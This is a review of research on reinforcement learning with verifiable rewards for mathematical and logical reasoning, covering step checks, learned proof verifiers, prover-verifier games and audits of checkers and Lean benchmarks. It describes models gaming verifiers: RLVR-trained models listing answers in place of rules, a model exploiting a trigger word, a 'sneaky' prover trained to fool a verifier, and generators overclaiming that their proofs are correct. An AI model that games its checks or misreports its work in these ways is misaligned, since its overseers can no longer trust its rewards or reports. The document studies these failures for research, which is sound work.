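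Across six maths benchmarks, VeriGate raised average accuracy from 24.8% to 27.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of the relative improvements on each benchmark. Most of the 20% comes from one benchmark, on which the smaller model went from 15.1% to 27.7%. When Agrawal and colleagues removed the answer check from VeriGate and used only the learned scores as rewards, the smaller model's average fell to 21.7%, lower than with outcome rewards alone. Another method, which multiplies a solution's step scores into a single reward, reached only 10.0%.

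*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes PROGRS, a method that uses step scores for every problem. PROGRS takes each wrong solution's score and subtracts the average score of all the wrong solutions to the same problem. In one example, the problem is to maximize an expression in four variables. One solution sets all four equal and gets 0.75, but the true maximum is about 0.81. Because the solution is neat, it scores 0.736. The wrong solutions average 0.643, so its bonus is 0.093. The bonuses for wrong solutions average zero, but the better ones still get larger bonuses than the rest.

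Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 74.9% of a 500-problem MATH test when trained with PROGRS and 69.7% when trained with outcome rewards alone, even though PROGRS sampled half as many solutions per problem in training. On a 2023 maths competition, the figures were 59.0% and 52.0%. These are useful gains in accuracy, but Rezaei Ravari and colleagues didn't measure whether the steps became more valid. Agrawal and colleagues scored VeriGate's reasoning with a second learned verifier, but they compared VeriGate only with the method that multiplies the step scores together. Neither study shows whether learned step scores lead to sounder reasoning than outcome rewards do.

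### Accuracy and validity side by side

Two other studies measured both accuracy and reasoning, and compared step checks directly with outcome rewards.

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, used formal steps much like PROOF-R1's. Their method, PRoSFI, gives the whole response a single reward:

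- 1 if the answer is right and every step passes;
- 0.3 if the answer is right but any step fails;
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is right;
- 0 otherwise.

One bad step therefore lowers the reward as much as ten do. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 769 ProverQA problems and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judge whether the reasoning was sound. The judge can make mistakes, but it is separate from the program that set the reward. They also had the model write complete proofs in Lean, a formal proof language, but only 14% of its responses to the hard problems earned the full reward.

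PRoSFI reached 93.0% accuracy on the hard ProverQA problems, while PROOF-R1 reached 44.9% from the same starting model, but the tests differed. Chen and colleagues excluded every problem whose correct answer is "uncertain" from the PRoSFI experiments, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept these problems for PROOF-R1 and trained only a small add-on to the model's weights. Comparisons within each paper are much more reliable. The exclusion also meant that PRoSFI's model wasn't trained to recognize when the premises don't settle a question.

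*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks factual claims instead of logical steps. Its method, verifiable process supervision (VPS), begins with supervised training on 10,000 chess analyses in a fixed format. During reinforcement learning, the model lists candidate moves and makes claims about each one, such as which piece the move captures and how likely it is to win. A program checks the claims against the rules of chess and the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The reward gives more weight to the kinds of claims the model gets wrong most often. In a second experiment, the researchers checked the arithmetic in a 0.6-billion-parameter model's solutions to grade-school word problems.

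The table compares each method with outcome rewards. In the truth-teller puzzles, some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the model has to work out who is who.

| Task | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, step checks | Measure of reasoning | Outcome reward | Step checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard logic problems (PRoSFI) | 91.3% | 93.0% | Right answer with sound reasoning | 22.0% | 76.1% |
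| Truth-teller puzzles with 8 people (PRoSFI) | 94.3% | 97.4% | Right answer with sound reasoning | 47.9% | 80.9% |
| Chess, Qwen3-8B (VPS) | 53.4% | 53.6% | Chosen move has the best stated win rate | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B (VPS) | 54.1% | 54.5% | Chosen move has the best stated win rate | 31.2% | 98.5% |
| Word problems (VPS) | 76.0% | 76.3% | Arithmetic steps that are correct | 65.8% | 90.5% |

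Outcome rewards can do a lot of damage, as the Llama chess model shows. After supervised training alone, the model recommended the move to which it had given the highest win rate in 97.8% of positions. Outcome rewards then more than doubled its accuracy but cut this agreement to 31.2%, so a user who read the analysis to understand the recommendation would usually have been misled. The model's stated win rates also became much less accurate.

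VPS improved the claims without reducing accuracy. The accuracy result is the more useful one, because VPS rewarded correct claims and their improvement isn't surprising. Kim and colleagues also had three language models rate the chess explanations. Qwen3-8B's explanations scored 3.4 out of 5 with VPS and 2.6 with outcome rewards, at almost the same accuracy, although the outcome-only model in this comparison had no supervised training on chess analyses.

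Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on grade-school word problems with five mixtures of step and outcome rewards. For three of the mixtures, they judged the validity of the traces on 45 problems.

| Reward | Correct answers | Valid traces out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 27 |
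| Half and half | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 18 |

The step-only reward gave the best accuracy but the fewest valid traces, although the paper's abstract reports that it produced more valid steps. This is probably because the reward counted steps whose numbers matched those in a reference solution, without testing whether one step followed from another. A model could earn it by producing the right numbers in a muddled argument, and the step-only traces were often long and contradictory. The last number in a reference solution is usually the answer, so the step reward also partly rewarded correct answers. Palandye and colleagues ran each mixture only once, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

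When a program checked the formal steps or claims themselves, validity improved more reliably than accuracy. Compared with outcome rewards, this checking raised measures of reasoning by 25 to 67 points and accuracy by about 3 points at most. On the hard logic problems, accuracy had little room to rise because outcome rewards had already brought it to 91%. Only about 24% of the right answers came with sound reasoning under outcome rewards, compared with about 82% under PRoSFI. But chess accuracy had far more room to rise and still hardly changed, so limited room for improvement can't be the whole explanation. The chess models could learn to pick good moves without describing them correctly, and learning to describe them correctly didn't make the moves much better.

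## Experiments with learned verifiers for proofs in ordinary language

PROOF-R1's solver can check steps exactly because each problem supplies its premises in formal logic. Mathematicians mostly write proofs in prose, and an answer key doesn't help with proof problems because the conclusion is already given. A model could write its proofs in Lean, but this takes a lot of computation. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens for an average problem from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. A learned verifier that reads prose is an alternative that takes less computation.

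A learned verifier can check proofs in ordinary language, but it lacks soundness, the guarantee that every accepted proof is correct. It has a false-accept rate (the share of wrong proofs it accepts) and a false-reject rate (the share of correct proofs it rejects). Both rates describe only the proofs in the test and may not hold once a model trains against the verifier.

### Training a verifier on graded proofs

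In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that both writes and grades proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained it in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scored 0.

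The verifier receives a problem and a proof, but no reference solution. It lists the flaws it finds and then gives a score. If the mathematicians gave the proof a score of s and the verifier gives it s′, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a bad proof 0, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. So mathematicians also graded the verifier's reports, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier, a second model that judges whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the same meta-verifier supplied the reward, part of the rise may come from reports that score higher without being better.

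### Paying for an honest self-assessment

The researchers next used the verifier to train a generator, the model that writes the proofs. When they asked a generator to write a proof and grade it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

```
reward = 0.76 · (verifier's score for the proof)
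       + 0.24 · (1 − |own score − verifier's score|) · (meta-verification score)
```

The table gives the reward for several cases, assuming the best possible meta-verification score.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike an ordinary outcome reward, this one gives the generator 0.24 for admitting that its proof failed and nothing for claiming that a failed proof is correct. But it compares the self-assessment with the verifier's score, which may be wrong, so it favours honesty only where the verifier is right. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof 1, a generator that reports the flaw and scores itself 0 gets 0.76, while one that claims the proof is complete gets 1.

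### Labelling harder proofs without people

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new graded examples. Shao and colleagues used more computation to automate the grading. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier assess every reported flaw several times. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no flaws from any run, the proof got a score of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

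This works because confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. The last two rounds of training used no human labels, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, though they give no figure. However, running the verifier repeatedly can't help with a type of error that it never detects. The proof gets a 1, and training on that label teaches the next verifier to accept the same error.

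### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 points. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human scored 90.

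These results are good evidence that a learned verifier can guide a model to correct proofs. The evidence on honesty is weaker. Shao and colleagues say that when the generator failed to solve a problem, it typically identified real flaws in its own proof, but they don't say how often. They also don't compare this generator with one trained without the self-assessment reward.

The scores no longer stand out. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also got 35 points in 2025, and in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get all 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants got one, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

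A more informative successor is an open system from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. Official graders gave its proofs 30 points at the 2026 IMO, one above the gold threshold. For reinforcement learning, the team copied DeepSeek's reward but set the weight on self-assessment to zero, so a system can evidently reach gold without that part of the reward. The team didn't measure whether dropping it made the model more inclined to overclaim.

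### A prover that tries to cheat

DeepSeek's verifier learned from mistakes that a generator made while trying to write correct proofs. In an older OpenAI paper, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to make mistakes on purpose. They borrowed the roles of prover and verifier from interactive proofs but trained the verifier too.

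"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" studies how to train models to write solutions that people can check. A model from the GPT-4 family, trained only to get the final answers to grade-school word problems right, became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

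Each round of the game has two phases:

1. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Its examples come from the starting prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover gets an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it.

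Both models restart from their original weights in every round. Only the verifier's examples change, to include the previous round's best deceptions.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The verifier's size mattered a lot. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute withstood every attack within the 8,000 training steps allowed. Against one with a thousandth, some attacks still succeeded several rounds later. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

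The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which had trained on human-written mathematics, although the helpful prover solved far more problems. So the game kept solutions readable, unlike training on answers alone, but didn't make them easier to check than the starting model's. The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

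The helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on answers. This loss is called the legibility tax. The game also requires the correct answer to every training problem, because without it there is no way to tell which prover has succeeded.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could make the solution readable. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for accuracy and froze it. A "faithful" translator then learned to rewrite the solver's work convincingly while keeping its answer, and a "sneaky" translator learned to argue for wrong answers. The solver and translators were copies of Llama-2-7B, and the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model.

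| Model | Correct answers to word problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy disappears largely because the translator's job is to copy the answer, which it did on 99.8% of test problems. Kim and Lee also acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done so badly because its prover had to write a checkable solution without reasoning first. More importantly, they ran no test with people. The translations looked shorter and better organized, but nobody has measured whether they are easier to check.

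The design also raises a problem for honesty. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and a translator that keeps a wrong answer has to produce an argument for it. Kim and Lee point out that when the solver is wrong in their theoretical version of the game, both translators try to get a wrong answer accepted. Their training reward reduces this incentive by penalizing very convincing translations of wrong answers. Even when the answer is right, the translation is written after the solver has reached it, so it may leave out whatever led the solver there.

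### One objection is enough

Running a verifier several times reduces its errors only if the results are combined sensibly. If a verifier detects a certain flaw 30% of the time, a majority of five independent runs will detect it only 16% of the time, but at least one run will detect it 83% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore reject a proof if any run reports an error, a method they call pessimistic verification. This method also rejects more correct proofs. If each run wrongly reports an error in a correct proof 3% of the time, five runs will reject 14% of such proofs.

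The best version of the method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first objection. On 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, it raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but the share of correct proofs the model accepted fell from 92% to 85%. Majority voting improved the results very little.

Huang and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro solve the 2025 IMO problems and revise its proofs after each objection. It scored 13 points without checking, 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the halving method, which used fewer tokens than the twelve checks. Most of the gain came from one problem, on which the score rose from 0 to 7.

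NVIDIA's system applies the same principle. Its search accepts a proof only if it receives full marks in all 16 judgments, eight from each of two verifiers. Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule on 300 proofs, chosen to include many difficult ones, and used a jury of three models from other companies as the standard.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
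|---|---|---|
| General model, 8 of 8 judgments | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Verifier trained by imitation, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Two trained verifiers, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| Two trained verifiers, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Two trained verifiers, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |

Rejecting four out of five correct proofs is tolerable in a search because the system can keep revising, but accepting a wrong proof ends the search.

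The 1.1% corresponds to two proofs, but the strictest rule accepted only 25, so 8% of the accepted proofs fell short of full marks. One had a minor formal slip. The other scored 0 because it relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a counterexample refuted its answer. All three NVIDIA models had given it full marks in all eight of their judgments. Runs with independent errors would almost never all give a wrong proof full marks, so the calculation above is too optimistic for errors that the models share.

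Models from different companies can share errors too. At the 2026 IMO, both NVIDIA's verifiers and the outside jury estimated the system's score at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave it. The difference came entirely from the two problems the system failed to solve, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot the models share. The table's false-accept rates were measured against the same jury's judgments, so the true rates may be higher.

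### Lean as a witness on single steps

Another way to reduce errors is to use a formal checker for the parts of a proof that it can handle. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the first wrong step in a prose proof. A language model splits the proof into small steps, picks out suspicious ones, and writes each as a statement in Lean. A second check compares the statement with the original prose. If they match, the system tries to prove either the statement or its negation in Lean, and treats a failed search as inconclusive.

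In one example, a proof derives 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concludes that a = 4/3. Lean confirms that this is wrong. The paper's commentary gives 4/5 as the correction, but this is also wrong. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. Lean had checked only that a isn't 4/3, not the commentary, which was in ordinary prose.

On 350 olympiad-level proofs in algebra and number theory, GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right verdict, including the location of any error, 72.3% of the time on its own and 81.4% with FaithSieve. Without Lean and the other formal checks, FaithSieve scored 73.4%. A looser comparison between Lean statements and prose can let a valid proof of the wrong statement mislead the system, and it lowered accuracy to 70.9%, slightly below GPT-5.4 on its own.

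FaithSieve reduced false alarms but not missed errors. GPT-5.4 alone rejected 33 of the 153 correct proofs and FaithSieve rejected 14, but each accepted 8 of the 197 flawed ones. On 200 university-level proofs, false alarms fell from 22 to 9 while missed errors rose from 4 to 6. Pessimistic verification instead targets missed errors, which matter more for a training reward because reinforcement learning makes the errors a verifier misses more common.

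The check that the Lean matches the prose is also learned, and it is weak. Human experts found 20 unfaithful statements in a sample of 135, and the check had passed 13 of them. FaithSieve also used about 137 times as many tokens per proof as a direct verdict. The extra computation doesn't explain its advantage, though. In a test with a smaller model on other reasoning problems, Wang and colleagues used the same number of tokens for 241 votes per problem, which gave 51% accuracy, compared with 61% for FaithSieve.

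### Graders who disagree

Olympiad proofs are about the easiest prose to grade, since a step either follows or doesn't and the official graders share a marking scheme, but experts still make mistakes. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but the benchmark's human graders had marked correct. Nine contained serious errors that the graders had missed, and in two GPT-5's objection was nonsense. The other nine had small slips, and whether those should fail a proof depends on the grader's standards. Research problems can be harder to mark. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model on one set of ten got "six or seven" right in June 2026.

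A second look can settle whether a grader missed an error, but not how strict a grader should be. In a dispute over why a company failed, much of the disagreement would be about standards or how much weight to give each piece of evidence, so the methods above would work differently. If one in five competent readers objected to a reasonable account, a rule requiring 16 independent approvals would pass it only 3% of the time. Training on such a rule would probably favour accounts that say nothing anyone could dispute.

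DeepSeek's automatic labels would have a similar problem, because the meta-verifier would confirm whichever objections its original graders considered fair. The prover-verifier game would lack the correct answers it needs, and FaithSieve would have little to translate into Lean. Developers often grade such subjects with rubrics (lists of written criteria), but a rubric also depends on someone's standards. Close agreement with mathematics graders is therefore no evidence that a learned verifier would be reliable on questions that divide experts.

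## Audits of checkers and of the statements they check

Experts can disagree about how complete a proof has to be, whereas an automated checker applies the same rules every time. The checker can still approve the wrong thing. For example, a checker that tests sorting programs on three lists may accept a program that fails on a fourth. This is a fault in the checker, and more tests would reduce it.

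Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, describe the other fault, a specification that leaves out a requirement. In their example, a developer writes a specification that requires the output to be in increasing order, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets it. A program that always returns an empty list would also meet it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The checker has worked correctly, but the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

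### Lists of answers instead of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether it gives the correct directions. A model can pass this test without finding any rule, by listing which trains go east.

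The researchers checked each answer twice to expose those that list names instead of stating a rule, such as one about red cars. The second check used a copy of the puzzle with new names for the trains and cars but the same colours and other properties, so only rules about those properties still worked.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which the researchers classify as models without RLVR, never took this shortcut. The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, took it repeatedly. Of the 498 shortcuts, 458 were on the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5-mini took none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers disguised the list as a rule.

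These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison can't show what caused the shortcuts. A training experiment by Helff and colleagues is better evidence. They trained two copies of the same base model and changed only the checker. With the usual checker, a gap between the reward and the score on renamed puzzles opened partway through training and kept growing. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. Training with the usual checker therefore caused the shortcut, at least on this one family of puzzles.

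### Tests that miss bugs

Weak tests don't always have this effect. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and its extension, MBPP+, adds about 105 more per task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 of these tasks. One arm rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and the other rewarded them for passing the extra ones. Zhang preregistered the main comparison.

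The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, scored with the extra tests, the model trained on the original tests was 0.20 points behind the model trained with the extra tests. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Two other models of about the same size showed similarly small gaps.

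Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. But their share of the rewards didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Zhang concludes that training mostly selected errors the model was already making. The study covered only 400 training steps with small models, so a longer run or a stronger model might still learn to exploit the tests.

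A small audit before training also predicted on which tasks the tests would reward wrong programs. Zhang sampled only 16 solutions per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The ranking of tasks by this count closely matched their ranking by wrongly given rewards during training, with a correlation of 0.80.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training on an imperfect checker makes a model worse. Let p be the share of answers the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They assume the checker never rejects a correct answer, so the share of correct answers is p(1 − q).

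Suppose training raises p from 0.50 to 0.60 and q from 0.10 to 0.30. The average reward rises by 10 points. The share of correct answers falls from 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 to 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. In general, correctness falls while reward rises whenever

```
p · (rate of change of q)  >  (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)
```

The left side is the loss from accepted answers becoming worse, and the right side is the gain from having more of them.

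Two effects determine whether q grows. First, accepted errors earn reward, so the more common they already are, the more strongly training reinforces them. The second effect depends on what accepted errors have in common with correct answers. For example, if correct answers are longer than rejected ones and accepted errors are longer still, training that favours length will favour the errors most. This second effect can also shrink q.

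Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor relying only on the training logs can detect the problem. The checker gives the same rewards whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong, so the model, its answers and the logs develop in the same way in both cases. In practice, a person reading the train puzzles would recognize a list of names as a failure, but they would be relying on their knowledge of what the task was for.

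The proposed remedy is to audit some accepted answers for correctness and use the results to correct each training update. With a strong enough correction, the update makes the audited kind of error less likely and correct answers more likely. In a language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell. Adding the correction reversed the decline.

### Why studies disagree about noisy checkers

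Some researchers have found that RLVR tolerates a lot of checker error, while others have found that a small amount ruins it. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and attributed most of the disagreement to differences in the kind of error.

Consider purely random errors. Say the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. Under GRPO, only the difference between them matters:

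```
J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7
```

When J is between 0 and 1, the training signal is weaker than a perfect checker's (J = 1), but correct answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below 0 wrong answers earn more on average.

In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with the checker's verdicts reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct verdicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, where J is still 0.4.

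Results with Qwen also call for caution. Training with random rewards raised the score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on the same test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen's earlier training data contained the test problems. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

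A checker's error is much more dangerous when the model can trigger it. In one arithmetic experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular irrelevant word, even if the answer was wrong. The model learned to write the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When a different trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. A low initial error rate is therefore little protection if the model can find a reliable trigger.

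It also matters whether a checker rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. Programs that match final answers against a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers, often because of notation, as when the key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. These errors slow learning but don't reward wrong answers. Language models acting as judges more often err by accepting wrong answers, including when they grade with rubrics. Their error rates can also change during training. One learned verifier rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

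In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer a more specific explanation for the disagreement. They base it on a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every answer. The model has about 100,000 parameters and answers 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each problem, the checker accepts the right answer and one wrong number.

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 17 as the answer to 6 × 7. If it rejects 17 for the other 63 problems, training on those problems makes 17 less likely for 6 × 7 too, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. If the checker accepts 17 for every problem, training on each one makes 17 more likely.

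Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong number, this fell to 2.5% after training, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all the problems shared the same wrong number, an average of 16.0% of accepted answers were wrong and accuracy averaged 84.0%, although the checker made exactly as many errors. The 16.0% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and whether a shared error grows or shrinks depends on the learning rate. But sharing a wrong number among more problems consistently led to more accepted errors, except at a learning rate so high that training broke down. The effect disappeared when each problem had separate parameters.

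This explanation fits the two larger experiments. In Zhang's largest group of accepted errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no common mistake to learn, but listing the trains works on every train puzzle. Li and colleagues call the explanation a hypothesis because their model is tiny. If it holds, counting a checker's errors is a poor way to decide what to fix. In their experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

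### Three versions of one theorem

A proof checker such as Lean rules out nearly all of these errors, but someone still has to write the formal statement to be proved. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate the difficulty of doing this with the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the number line, a compact set is bounded and contains its boundary points, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive. The following Lean versions are lightly adapted from theirs.

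```
-- A: the intended theorem
theorem A (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ) (h₁ : IsCompact K)
    (h₂ : ContinuousOn f K) (h₃ : K.Nonempty) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

-- B: K may be empty
theorem B (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ) (h₁ : IsCompact K)
    (h₂ : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

-- C: "there is" and "for every" have changed places
theorem C (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ) (h₁ : IsCompact K)
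    (h₂ : ContinuousOn f K) (h₃ : K.Nonempty) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Version A means that some point x in K has a value at least as high as every other point's. Version B is false, because the empty set is compact and contains no point x. The English sentence also omits the condition that K is nonempty, since mathematicians take it for granted, so a faithful translation has to add it. Version C means that for every point y, some point x has a value at least as high. Taking x to be y proves this without using continuity or compactness.

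Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. B cannot be proved in Lean, so a model that fails on it looks weaker than it is. Lean does accept a proof of C, and a training program would reward that proof as much as a proof of the real theorem.

Mohammad and Sheikh found that a leading system for translating mathematics into Lean changed the meaning of 19.4% of statements. They built a test from 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, many with deliberate errors. At a 3% false-alarm rate, checking whether Lean could prove the statement caught 41% of the errors, and asking a language model caught 63%.

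Their own method caught 90%. It tests what a formal statement implies and what implies it. For instance, one translation dropped the word "closed" from a theorem about continuous functions on closed intervals. The altered version implied something false about the function 1/x between 0 and 1, which exposed the error. The method can't detect a change that affects none of the consequences it tests.

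### Defects in published benchmarks

Researchers test theorem-proving models on collections of formal problems, and developers can reward models in training for solving the same kind of problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five well-known Lean collections, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and a program could certify the defect for 398 of them, for example with a counterexample.

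Neither number is an error rate, because the versions overlap and one problem can raise several warnings. The defects are also spread very unevenly across collections. ProverBench, which has 325 problems, accounts for 208 of the 398 certified defects. FormalMath, the largest collection, has 141 among 5,560 problems, or about 2.5%. These counts leave out most errors of meaning, because an automatic check can't certify them.

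Some warnings come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. A formula that looks right can therefore mean something else in Lean.

Defects in the statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 impossible problems by hand. Two proving models that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. In another collection, correcting statements that were too easy lowered the models' scores. The researchers also describe an AI system that solved problem 124 in a list of questions by Paul Erdős, but in a weaker form than he intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

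At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed because of a bug in an earlier version of Lean's software, outside the small core that checks proofs. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug and released a stricter checking program called comparator.

Program specifications can contain errors more often than mathematical statements do. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks, each with an English description and a human-written specification in Lean. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Earlier automated testing had flagged only 18 tasks.

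In the CLEVER benchmark, a model must write its own specification and prove it equivalent to the human-written one. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a reasonable specification for 159 tasks, but only 67 counted as equivalent. The agents made most of the judgments about which specifications were reasonable, though Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work. The human-written specification was often wrong. In 13 tasks, the English description allowed more than one sensible reading, so even a flawless human-written specification would have ruled out some good answers. Used as a training reward, this test would have penalized many correct specifications and encouraged the model to copy the benchmark's mistakes.

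### Translating specifications back into English

Most people who commission software can't read a formal specification, so they need another way to compare it with what they asked for. Amster and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,234 English requirements, each with a formal version in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. Dafny is a language for programs with built-in specifications, and the other three are proof systems. About a third of the formal versions contain harmless rewrites, so that a model can't succeed by treating every sign of editing as an error. All 182 defective Dafny examples still pass Dafny's verification.

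The researchers' tool, also called claimcheck, has one language model translate the formal version into English without access to the original requirement. Another model then compares the translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list, but the blind translation describes removing the last element, which makes the mismatch obvious. A model given the requirement might have misread the formula as matching it.

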